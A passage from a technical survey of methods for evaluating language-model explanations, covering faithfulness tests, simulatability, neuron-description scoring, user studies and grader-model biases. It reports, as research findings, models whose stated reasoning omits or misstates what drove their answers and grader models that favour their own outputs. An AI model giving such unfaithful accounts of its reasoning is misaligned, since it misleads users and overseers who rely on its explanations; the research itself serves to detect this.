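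Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) raise a related objection in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. The test cannot distinguish reliance on the reasoning from reliance on the question when the model can answer almost as well without the reasoning. The ARC Easy score of 0.02 is an example. The model already answered 96% of those questions correctly, so it had little need of the reasoning, which may still have described a sound route to the answer. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that answers with and without reasoning matched mostly on questions where the model already held strong beliefs. Unfaithfulness by itself was more likely where the model's beliefs were weak.

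These tests also depend on what the altered text means. Lanham and colleagues found that at least 80% of their generated mistakes were plausible. The other altered sentences may not have contained a real mistake, in which case an unchanged answer would not indicate a fault. A paraphrase can also distort the result if it drops a step or corrects an error.

A newer design, used in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), inserts a thought into the model's chain of thought. The thought tells the model to leave out an expected item, such as Einstein, and gives a justification, such as that pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name or, more extremely, hatred of humans. The researchers then check whether the model discloses this influence. Because the evaluator knows that the reason appeared in the chain of thought, a later explanation that omits it cannot be defended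 by claiming that the reason was never there.

### Comparing attributions for the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank avoid altered sentences and keyword searches with a measure called CC-SHAP. It compares the parts of the input that influenced the answer with the parts that influenced the explanation. For each input token, they estimate a Shapley value, which is the token's average effect on the output's probability when it joins different subsets of the other tokens. They then proceed as follows:

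1. Compute a Shapley value $\phi_j$ for each input token $j$ and each token of the answer.
2. Divide by the sum of the absolute values, $r_j = \phi_j / \sum_i |\phi_i|$, so that large and small outputs are comparable.
3. Average these ratios over all the tokens of the answer.
4. Do the same for the explanation.
5. Compute the cosine similarity between the two lists of averages.

The result lies between −1 and 1. Suppose that for Maria's prompt, the infection, the allergy and the question contribute 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to the answer, but 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the explanation. The similarity is 0.68.

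On 100 of the sentence-pair problems that Atanasova and colleagues also used, explanations written after the answer averaged 0.13 for the chat version of Llama 2 7B and −0.11 for the version without chat training. The method ignores what the explanation says, so it needs no judgement about whether two texts mean the same. A wrong explanation, such as "Maria is allergic to azithromycin, so she should take it", could draw on the allergy sentence as strongly as a correct one does. Shapley values also come from masking parts of the input, so they share the problems of other removal methods.

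Parcalabescu and Frank argue that CC-SHAP and all the earlier tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, rather than faithfulness. A model could produce consistent answers and explanations through quite different internal processes, so a good score does not prove that an explanation is faithful. A bad score can still reveal a specific fault, such as an explanation that describes independent checking when the answer reliably follows the hint.

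They also ran the earlier tests on the same models and data. The table gives the share of explanations that each test counted as faithful on the sentence-pair problems.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 65% | 58% |
| Planted hint | 1% | 100% |
| Truncated reasoning | 53% | 0% |
| Filler | 57% | 0% |
| Added mistake | 58% | 0% |
| Paraphrased reasoning | 47% | 100% |

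GPT-2, a much weaker model, mostly kept its answer whatever the researchers changed. An unchanged answer counts as faithful when the change is a hint or a paraphrase, but as unfaithful when it is a cut, a mistake or a row of dots. GPT-2 therefore received both perfect scores and zeros for the same behavior.

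## Testing an explanation by what it lets an observer predict

If a model's explanation of Maria's prescription is accurate, someone who reads it should get better at guessing what the model will recommend to other patients. Simulatability is the size of that improvement. The evaluator asks an observer to predict the model's outputs without the explanation and then with it, and subtracts:

$$\text{simulatability} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}$$

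Accuracy is the share of outputs that the observer predicts correctly, whether or not the outputs are right. The observer can be a person or another language model. The evaluator compares each prediction with the output of the model being explained, so nobody has to know the true explanation.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used two versions of the prediction task. In forward simulation, the observer predicts the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicts the output for an altered input. Students made over 2,100 predictions about two classifiers, one for film reviews and one for people's income level, based on census records. The test cases included equal numbers of right and wrong classifications, so students couldn't do well just by working out the correct answer.

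Only two of the five explanation methods produced a clear gain. LIME raised observers' accuracy by 11 percentage points on the census records but by only 1 point on film reviews, well within the margin of error. A method that shows observers a similar known case raised their accuracy by nearly 10 points in counterfactual simulation.

### What the observer already knows

Suppose a model has chosen drugs for ten patients. An office worker correctly predicts 6 of the 10 choices without an explanation and 8 with one, so the explanation scores 0.2, the gain in accuracy. A pharmacist, who knows which drugs suit which allergies, predicts 8 of 10 either way, so the same explanation scores zero. A zero can mean that the explanation is uninformative, or that the observer already knew what it contains.

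The same thing happens when the observers are language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used yes-or-no questions that require several facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Self-explanations raised a weaker observer's accuracy by about 0.31 and a stronger one's by about 0.15. When the questions came with extra background facts, the stronger observer was right 63% of the time without an explanation, compared with 41% for the weaker one. Scores will therefore change as observers improve, even if the explanations stay the same.

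Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

The office worker's normalised gain is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, and the pharmacist's is still zero. The division corrects for how much an observer could improve, but not for what the observer already knows.

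### Explanations that give the answer away

Forward simulation has a loophole. If the explanation reads "Maria should take azithromycin because she is allergic to penicillin", the observer can copy the drug's name and be right without learning how the model chooses drugs. Researchers call this leakage. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimate that explanations written by people leak the answer about 85% of the time for commonsense questions and 97% of the time for sentence-pair problems. They don't consider leakage a fault, since a good explanation often states its conclusion, but they want to know what else the explanation contributes. Their correction has three steps:

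1. Show the observer the explanation without the input. If the observer can still predict the output, the explanation counts as leaking.
2. Compute the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations.
3. Average the two gains, giving each group equal weight.

$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy from 0.60 to 1.00, while the other 20 lower it from 0.60 to 0.55. The ordinary gain, averaged over all 100 explanations, is 0.31. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) gives the two groups equal weight, so it is (0.40 − 0.05)/2, or 0.175.

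The table shows results for sentence-pair problems, with a small language model as the observer. LAS is in percentage points.

| Source of the explanations | Accuracy with explanation | LAS |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4% | 4.3 |
| A model that explains without seeing its answer | 93.7% | −15.8 |
| A model that writes one explanation for each possible answer | 99.8% | 6.7 |

The model's non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the observer, despite the accuracy of 93.7%. The correction also has weaknesses. In the example above, the gain of 0.40 still comes from explanations that give the answer away, and LAS only limits their share of the score to half. If 97% of explanations leak, the remaining 3% determine the other half of the score, so a few unusual cases can have a large effect.

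The observer can also misjudge leakage. Three of the researchers took its place for 600 cases, and their judgements of leakage correlated with the observer's at 0.53. For the gains from individual explanations, the correlation was only 0.29.

### Predicting answers to related questions

Asking an observer to predict the model's answer to a different input makes it much harder to succeed by copying the answer from the explanation. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied this test, called counterfactual simulation, to free-text explanations. If a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, an observer would expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the observer about the model, even though "no" is correct.

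In one of their real examples, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT sandwich, which contains bacon, in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said pork belly was not.

The procedure starts with a language model, which reads the explanation and writes related questions. People then decide which answer the explanation implies for each question, if any. They may use common knowledge to fill gaps, but they have to follow the explanation even if they think it is wrong. Questions for which it implies no answer drop out. Let $C$ be the set of remaining questions, $h(x')$ the answer people infer for question $x'$, and $M(x')$ the model's actual answer. Then

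$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{number of questions in } C \text{ with } h(x') = M(x')}{\text{number of questions in } C}$$

If the explanation implies answers to six of ten questions and the model gives the implied answer to five of those six, precision is 0.83. A second score, generality, is 1 minus the average similarity between the questions in $C$. It is higher for explanations that apply to a wider variety of questions.

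For yes-or-no questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Reasoning written before the answer scored no higher overall than explanations written afterwards. When Chen and colleagues made a model write an explanation for the answer it had not given, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the test can detect very bad explanations. Precision had almost no correlation (0.012) with readers' ratings of how plausible the explanations were.

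Precision does not measure how much an explanation improves an observer's predictions, however, because no observer predicts the answers without the explanation for comparison. An observer who could already predict 80% of the answers would learn little from an explanation with a precision of 80%.

The choice of test questions matters as much as the scoring formula. Suppose a model recommends azithromycin whenever a prompt contains the word "allergic", but explains that penicillins are dangerous for people with a penicillin allergy. This explanation would correctly predict the model's recommendation for ten more patients described as allergic to penicillin. It would fail for a patient described as allergic only to peanuts, because the model would still recommend azithromycin even though a peanut allergy is no reason to avoid penicillins.

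A high simulatability score is therefore better evidence that an explanation is useful than that it is faithful. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes simulatability as a measure of usefulness, while Mayne and colleagues present it as a test of faithfulness. Treating it as a test of faithfulness is reasonable only when the test inputs can distinguish the stated reason from other likely reasons.

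Related questions can also be too remote from the original. Mayne and colleagues discuss a model that answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, with the explanation that a hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea 1 gram. The related question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the observer has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention.

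### When the output is a paragraph

An observer can predict a "yes" or "no" answer exactly, but not the wording of a whole summary. Measures of text similarity may also give a low score to two summaries that say the same thing. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore ask observers to predict only whether certain pieces of content will appear. They studied summaries of news articles and replies to medical questions from a Taiwanese health website.

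For each task, GPT-4 Turbo wrote an output and an explanation, and then three related inputs per explanation. It also split the explanation into small units of content. Student annotators checked whether all the units appeared in each new input. If they did, the input counted as simulatable, and the annotators checked how many units also appeared in the model's new output:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{units of the explanation found in the new output}}{\text{all units of the explanation}}$$

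Suppose the model explains that its summary should include the main event, a quotation and the number of people affected. A new article contains all three, but the model's summary of it leaves out the quotation, so precision is 2/3. Medical explanations need two lists: patient details, such as symptoms, which the annotators looked for in the new question, and recommendations, which they looked for in the new reply.

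| Task | Explanation written | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | before the output | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | after the output | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical advice | before the output | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical advice | after the output | 0.26 | 0.59 |

A larger automatic evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3 found a similar gap. Precision ranged from 0.66 to 0.93 for summaries and from 0.46 to 0.66 for medical advice. Limpijankit and colleagues conclude that models explain themselves better on skill-based tasks than on knowledge-based ones.

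That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the study has no condition without the explanation. Most news summaries mention the main event, so an observer could predict that without an explanation. Even with a precision of 0.89, the explanation might barely improve the observer's predictions. The study also prompted the model to keep its explanations of summaries abstract. An explanation such as "Include the most important information" would apply to almost any article and rarely be wrong, so it could score well on both generality and precision while giving the reader almost no information.

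The medical scores have different problems. GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% of those for summaries, and only 52 of 90 new medical questions were simulatable. The rule for simulatable inputs also ignores added information. In an example from Limpijankit and colleagues, a model might tell a user with chest pain during exercise to train less intensely. If the user adds that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might advise them to stop taking it. The new question counts as simulatable because it keeps all the original details, so the sensible change in advice lowers precision.

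Chen and colleagues suggested another test, in which the observer picks the model's real output from a set that also contains fakes. If the explanation is that names are important, the fakes should contain no names. The observer would not have to write a summary or compare two texts, and the evaluator could run the test with and without the explanation to measure how much it helps. Good fakes are hard to write, and an observer may recognise bad ones without using the explanation.

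### Results from 2026

The most favourable results come from Mayne and colleagues, who tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most of the cases were short descriptions made from records, such as a patient's age, sex and test results, followed by a yes-or-no question about heart disease. The second case in each pair came from the same dataset and differed in at most two features, so it was realistic and close to the first. Five language models, some of them among the 18 tested, served as observers.

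Self-explanations raised the observers' accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. This was 11% to 37% of the possible improvement, a measure called the normalised gain. The average normalised gain was highest for diabetes cases, at 43%, and lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6%. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, even an observer who always predicted the model's most likely answer would have had a normalised gain of only 78%, compared with the actual 36%.

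Mayne and colleagues also replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Self-explanations did better in all five model families, but by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside model lacks. The evidence is fair, but for the GPT-5 models, explanations from a model with no access to the one it was explaining still produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain.

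Between 6% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

A second comparison also found that much of the benefit depended little on the particular model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) asked three small models questions about Wikipedia passages. The observer, GPT-5 mini, then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows the percentage-point gains in exact matches. The attributions come from MExGen.

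| Explanation | Gain |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most important sentence, quoted in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Free-text explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| MExGen's attribution, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most important word, quoted in a fixed template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Chain of thought did best. Reading Llama's reasoning improved the observer's predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore came from information that was not specific to Llama. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage doesn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine. That helped the observer predict that the model would decline to give a founding date for the office, but the observer could have learned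 the same thing by reading the passage carefully.

Explanations helped people much less than they helped language models. In Hong and Roth's study, 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions with 61.4% accuracy without explanations and 63.4% with them, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this case to illustrate how a persuasive detail can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. The study is too small to establish the general size of the effect, but explanations that make people much more confident and hardly more accurate are a practical risk.

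The least favourable results come from open-ended prompts on which models made mistakes or behaved unusually. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five observers, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted how two Qwen models would respond to altered prompts. The models' ordinary explanations did not help the observers. Once trained to explain themselves, the models gave explanations that helped the weaker observers but misled the stronger ones, a difference that an average over all five would have hidden. The stronger observers were misled because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

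These results are compatible with those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks are so different. A model that sorts patient records may apply a fairly stable rule that it can state in a sentence, whereas strange behaviour in a long conversation may not follow any such rule. Strange behaviour is what people most need explained, so the favourable results don't yet cover the most important cases.

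### Predicting activations from a description

Researchers can test a description of a neuron in the same way, except that the observer predicts activations instead of answers. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used each description to predict the neuron's activation for every token of some test passages. Each description's score was based on the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Most descriptions scored poorly, but just over 1,000 scored 0.8 or more.

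Suppose a neuron responds only to the names of antibiotics. The table shows its activations for a four-word sentence and the activations a grader model might predict from each of two descriptions of the neuron.

| Word | Actual | "Antibiotics" | "Medical words" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| prescribed | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| azithromycin | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| yesterday | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correlation** | | 1.00 | 0.33 |

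Predicting a number for every token is expensive. In 2024, Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues proposed cheaper scores for features, which are patterns of activation that a separate network extracts from a model. Three of them work as follows:

- Detection: the grader reads the description and decides which passages activate the feature.
- Fuzzing: the grader sees passages with some words highlighted and decides whether those words are the ones that activate the feature.
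- Intervention: researchers strengthen the feature while the model writes, and the grader's task is to link the resulting change in the text to the description.

A vague description can do very well on detection. Suppose the test has ten passages about antibiotics, which activate the feature, and ten random passages, one of which is about heart surgery. A grader given the description "medical text" gets 19 of 20 right. If all ten inactive passages are about other medical topics, the grader gets only 10 of 20 right, which is no better than chance. In a collection of 10,000 passages, with 500 on medicine and 10 of those on antibiotics, the grader would be wrong about 490 of the 500 passages it picks out.

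Evaluators can expose vague descriptions by choosing inactive passages that closely resemble the active ones. Fuzzing also helps if the highlighted words include near misses such as "doctors". A description that is too narrow can score well when the active passages are too similar. If all of them mention azithromycin, the description "azithromycin" gets a perfect score even if the feature responds to every antibiotic.

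Detection and fuzzing test only what activates a feature, which may differ from what the feature does to the output. For example, a feature that responds to antibiotics might cause the model to write warnings about side effects. In 2025, Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions based on activating texts often miss such effects, and that adding information about the output improves them. The same year, Thomas Heap and colleagues reported that features from language models with random parameters received automatic scores similar to those of features from trained models. A high score therefore shows that a grader can recognise the texts that activate a feature, but not that the model has learned to use the feature.

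By 2026, researchers were also scoring written descriptions of whole sets of activations. Adam Karvonen and colleagues developed activation oracles, which are language models that take in another model's activations and answer questions about them. Evaluators can check the answers when they already know what information the activations should contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score a description by how accurately the activations can be reconstructed from it, instead of by how accurately a grader can use it to make predictions.

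Because the describing and rebuilding models learn together, they could come to rely on word choices that mean nothing special to a human reader. The reconstruction could then be accurate even if the description is partly false. An independent grader would avoid this risk. Evaluators could check for this reliance by rewording the descriptions, as Lanham and colleagues did with chains of thought, and seeing whether the reconstruction becomes much worse.

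## People and language models as judges of explanations

Evaluators can also ask a judge, either a person or a grader model, how good an explanation is. Both kinds of judge can read free text, so the method works for almost any explanation, but it is often unclear what the score measures.

### What a rating measures

Raters usually see the input, the output and the explanation. They score the explanation for qualities such as clarity, persuasiveness or usefulness, often on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. These scores measure how the explanation affects a reader.

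Suppose models A and B both recommend azithromycin for Maria and give the same explanation: "She is allergic to penicillin." Model A would have recommended amoxicillin if she had no allergy, while model B recommends azithromycin to everyone. The explanation is faithful for A and unfaithful for B, but raters see the same text in both cases and have no reason to rate it differently. More raters or a finer scale wouldn't help, because the models differ only in how they respond to other prompts, which the raters never see.

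Ratings of usefulness are an imperfect measure of an explanation's quality. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims. One group read explanations of the verdict, and another read explanations of the system's uncertainty. A control group read only a sentence that repeated the verdict and the system's percentage of certainty. On a scale from 1 to 7, the control group rated this sentence 4.70 for usefulness on average, while the real explanations received 5.12 and 4.98. Each participant saw only one kind of text, so the control group could not compare the sentence with a real explanation. Ratings also averaged 5.30 when the verdict was right and 4.56 when it was wrong, so they partly measured the quality of the answer.

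### Whether explanations help people catch errors

User studies can measure what people do with an explanation instead of what they think of it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 100 students to each solve ten puzzles by working out the missing panel of a visual pattern. One group of 20 worked alone, and four groups of 20 each received a different kind of AI support. The AI's answer was wrong for four of the ten puzzles. The study measured recovery, which is the share of these cases in which the student rejected the AI's answer and chose the correct one.

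Students who read a fluent explanation by a language model recovered in 13 of 80 cases (16.2%), while those who saw an AI's probabilities for all the answer options recovered in 30 of 80 (37.5%). But the test across all four AI-supported groups gave p = 0.055, so differences at least this large would arise by chance about one time in 18 if the kind of support made no difference. Also, Claude 3.7 Sonnet provided the explained answers, while a specialised puzzle-solving network provided the probabilities, and the network's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

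The ranking reversed in a study with 80 students and verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 provided the answers, 60% of which were correct.

| Support | Accepted correct answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
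| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems better than visual explanations do. The model also often assigned very high probabilities to its wrong LSAT answers, so the probabilities were a poor warning of errors. Even with the best support, students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

In an earlier abstract of the paper, Cohen and colleagues called trust, confidence and perceived clarity poor predictors of how well people and AI perform together. They dropped this claim from the revised paper, and the figures there give it little support. In both studies, the format rated highest for understanding, clarity and trust also had the highest accuracy. In a smaller experiment with 27 students, however, explanations raised confidence but not accuracy. Seeing the AI's answer raised the students' accuracy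 on the visual puzzles from 37.0% to 49.8%. With an explanation added, accuracy was 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

Explanations can also make people follow the AI more often without making their decisions more accurate. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). Their 320 participants predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student passed a course. Neutrally worded explanations by GPT-4o significantly increased how often participants followed its predictions, but did not significantly change their accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. Deliberately persuasive explanations did not improve accuracy either.

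Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, studied 257 medical students making diagnoses with an AI. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which was 73% of the time, and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The average benefit in such a study therefore depends on how often the researchers have the AI give the right answer, so averages from different studies are hard to compare.

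People do better when they have something to check the explanation against. In Warren and colleagues' study, participants could open two documents on which the verdict was based, then either use the verdict or ask for more research. They used correct verdicts 73.4% of the time and wrong ones 35.7% of the time, with no significant difference between types of explanation. Participants checked less when they got real explanations. In those groups, 55% and 57% opened all the documents, compared with 83% in the control group. Some participants said the explanations helped them find errors in the system's logic, particularly when an explanation conflicted with a document.

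### Preference and performance

The format people like best may not be the one that helps them most. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning. GPT-5 wrote all the reasoning, and the researchers kept only problems it had solved correctly in every format. They then inserted one error into some of the texts and asked 50 participants to find it. The table shows four of the formats, and a false alarm is a report of an error in an unaltered text.

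| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The plan format was the most popular, but participants located far more errors in plain chains of thought. They most often said errors were easiest to locate in the series of smaller problems, although that format had the highest false-alarm rate.

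These percentages come from few judgements, because each participant saw each format only once in this task. If about half of the texts were unaltered, the gap between 7.7% and 19.2% is about three judgements. Participants also saw all six versions of the same problem, and comparing them would make an inserted error easier to find. The difference in errors located is larger and more convincing.

The experiment measures how well people can check a written argument, but not faithfulness, because an altered text is no longer the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote.

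### How a grader model scores an explanation

A grader model can choose the better of two explanations, give a single explanation a score, or mark it against a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria. For Maria's prescription, a rubric might contain these items:

- The explanation names a fact about Maria that is in the prompt.
- It says why that fact rules out amoxicillin.
- It contains nothing that contradicts the prompt.

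The grader answers yes or no to each item, and the score is the share of items that pass. The explanation "She is allergic to penicillin, and amoxicillin is a penicillin" gets 3 out of 3. It would get the same score if model B had written it, even though the allergy played no part in B's recommendation.

*XAI-Arena* (Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) uses numerical scores instead. Its grader receives a description of the task, the type of model, the prediction and the explanation, along with a role to adopt, such as developer, manager or end user. It then rates eight qualities from 1 to 7 and justifies each rating. One of the eight is faithfulness, but the grader cannot run the model or change its input, so its faithfulness rating is an impression of the explanation, like its clarity rating.

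Fleischhauer and colleagues found that a language model's ratings of explanations had a rank correlation of 0.693 with human ratings, where 1 would mean the same order. This is fairly strong evidence that a language model can predict which explanations people will like, but they do not present the model as a direct substitute for people. The explanations they tested also described conventional models trained on tables of data, not language models.

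Agreement was weaker in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026), which concerns passages chosen to explain predicted outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights. It measures agreement between language models and a legal expert with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching verdicts and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If the expert and the grader each approve 80% of the passages, they will agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 76%, kappa is only 0.25.

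The better graders reached values between 0.2 and 0.4, usually described as fair agreement. These figures are uncertain because they come from only one expert and 30 documents, and the graders often disagreed with one another about the same document. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (2025), which compares human and model ratings of explanations for an iris flower classifier, also concludes that language models are not ready to replace human judges.

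### Biases of grader models

Most measurements of grader bias come from studies where graders judged summaries and ordinary replies, so the exact figures may not apply to explanations, but the biases would matter in any comparison of explanations.

Position bias means the verdict depends on which text the grader reads first. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four graders each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to choose a winner. Swapping the order reversed the verdict for 24% of pairs with the most stable grader and 53% with the least stable. Evaluators can run every comparison in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as ties, but many pairs may then have no winner.

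Graders also tend to favour longer replies. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, compares their choices with those of human annotators. GPT-4o mini favoured longer replies by 11.3 percentage points more than people did, though two smaller models favoured them slightly less than people did. When annotators called a pair a tie and the grader didn't, it chose the longer reply 68.7% of the time. A preference for length could reward less faithful chains of thought, which were longer on average in Anthropic's hint study.

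Self-preference is a tendency to favour one's own output. It matters whenever a model grades its own explanations. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured it with rubric items that a program could check, such as whether a text contains commas. They looked only at items that a text had failed and computed

$$\text{self-preference ratio} = \frac{\text{share wrongly passed in the grader's own texts}}{\text{average share wrongly passed in unrelated models' texts}}$$

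One measure of self-preference is the rate at which a grader wrongly passes failed items in its own texts, divided by its rate for other models' texts. For example, rates of 30% and 20% give a ratio of 1.5. Most graders had a ratio above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20 on programming tasks. On a medical benchmark with more subjective items, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote among graders from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

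Part of such a ratio may reflect the difficulty of the problems rather than self-preference. A model that fails a hard programming problem may also be unable to recognise wrong solutions to it, whoever wrote them. Weaker models also fail easy problems, where a strong grader will notice the errors. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), which repeats four well-known studies, attributes an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to graders' general uncertainty.

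Being told who wrote a text can itself bias a judge. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models graded sets of story requirements, which carry no trace of a model's writing style. The models showed no self-preference when they had no information about the source. Labelling a set as the grader's own raised its score, even if the label was false, and labelling it as another model's work lowered the score. Removing authors' names is therefore an easy precaution, though a grader might still recognise a familiar style in free text.

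When a model seems to prefer its own answers, those answers may in fact be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that models rank their own medical answers higher than other models rank the same answers. The paper does not compare the models with physicians, so some of those high rankings may be correct.

### LExT, a worked case

Some evaluators combine several automatic checks in one number. Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, propose such a score for the trustworthiness of explanations and test it on six small models answering medical questions. If $P$ is the plausibility score and $F$ the faithfulness score, both between 0 and 1, the total is their harmonic mean:

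$$\text{LExT} = \frac{2PF}{P + F}$$

An explanation with plausibility $P$ = 0.87 and faithfulness $F$ = 0.47 scores 0.61. The harmonic mean penalises imbalance between the two, so high plausibility cannot fully make up for low faithfulness.

Plausibility is the average of correctness and consistency. Correctness starts with the cosine similarity between the explanation and an expert's. Shailya and colleagues found this unreliable by itself. A garbled text that mentioned Kubernetes, a software system, had a similarity of 0.88 to an expert's advice about rib fractures. They therefore multiply the similarity by a weight:

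$$\text{weight} = \left(\frac{\text{medical terms shared with the expert's text}}{\text{medical terms in the explanation}}\right)^{0.2}$$

The garbled text contained no medical terms and got zero. But because the exponent is small, the weight penalizes missing terms only lightly. An explanation that shares only one of its five terms keeps 72% of its similarity score. Like the word-overlap measures, the weight does not detect a swap of the two drugs in Maria's advice.

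Consistency is 1 minus the variance of the similarity scores over repeated runs or reworded prompts. Variances of numbers between 0 and 1 are small, so this score is nearly always high. If four runs score 0.87 and a fifth produces nonsense that scores 0.32, consistency is still 0.95. All the published consistency scores lie between 0.964 and 0.999, so this half of the plausibility score barely distinguishes one model from another.

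The faithfulness score has three parts:

- Question answering: a larger model writes questions based on the explanation, and the model under test says whether the explanation answers each one. The score is the share of yes answers.
- Counterfactual stability: the larger model rewrites the explanation to support the opposite answer. The model under test does best if it then changes its answer.
- Contextual faithfulness: the model under test names five important keywords, and the evaluator removes them from the prompt. The model does best if it then says that it lacks information.

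The question-answering part is circular because the larger model derives the questions from the explanation they test. From "Maria should take azithromycin because she is pregnant", it might derive "Which drug should Maria take?" and "Why should she take it?" The explanation answers both questions, so it gets a perfect score, even though the prompt never mentions a pregnancy. This part tests whether the explanation is coherent and informative, but it doesn't compare the explanation with the prompt or with the cause of the recommendation, so a false explanation can score well.

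Even so, the six models scored only 0.11 to 0.21 on this part for one dataset and 0.15 to 0.51 for the other. Some of their explanations were incoherent. Small models may also have been bad at judging whether a text answers a question, in which case the score measures the wrong ability.

The other two parts at least change something and observe the result, but they can reward the wrong behaviour. If the rewritten explanation falsely claims that penicillin is safe for Maria, a model that still answers azithromycin gets the lowest mark for counterfactual stability, while a model that accepts the claim gets the highest. Contextual faithfulness rewards models that often answer "unknown". Shailya and colleagues note that this helped the medical model Meditron, which answers "unknown" by default.

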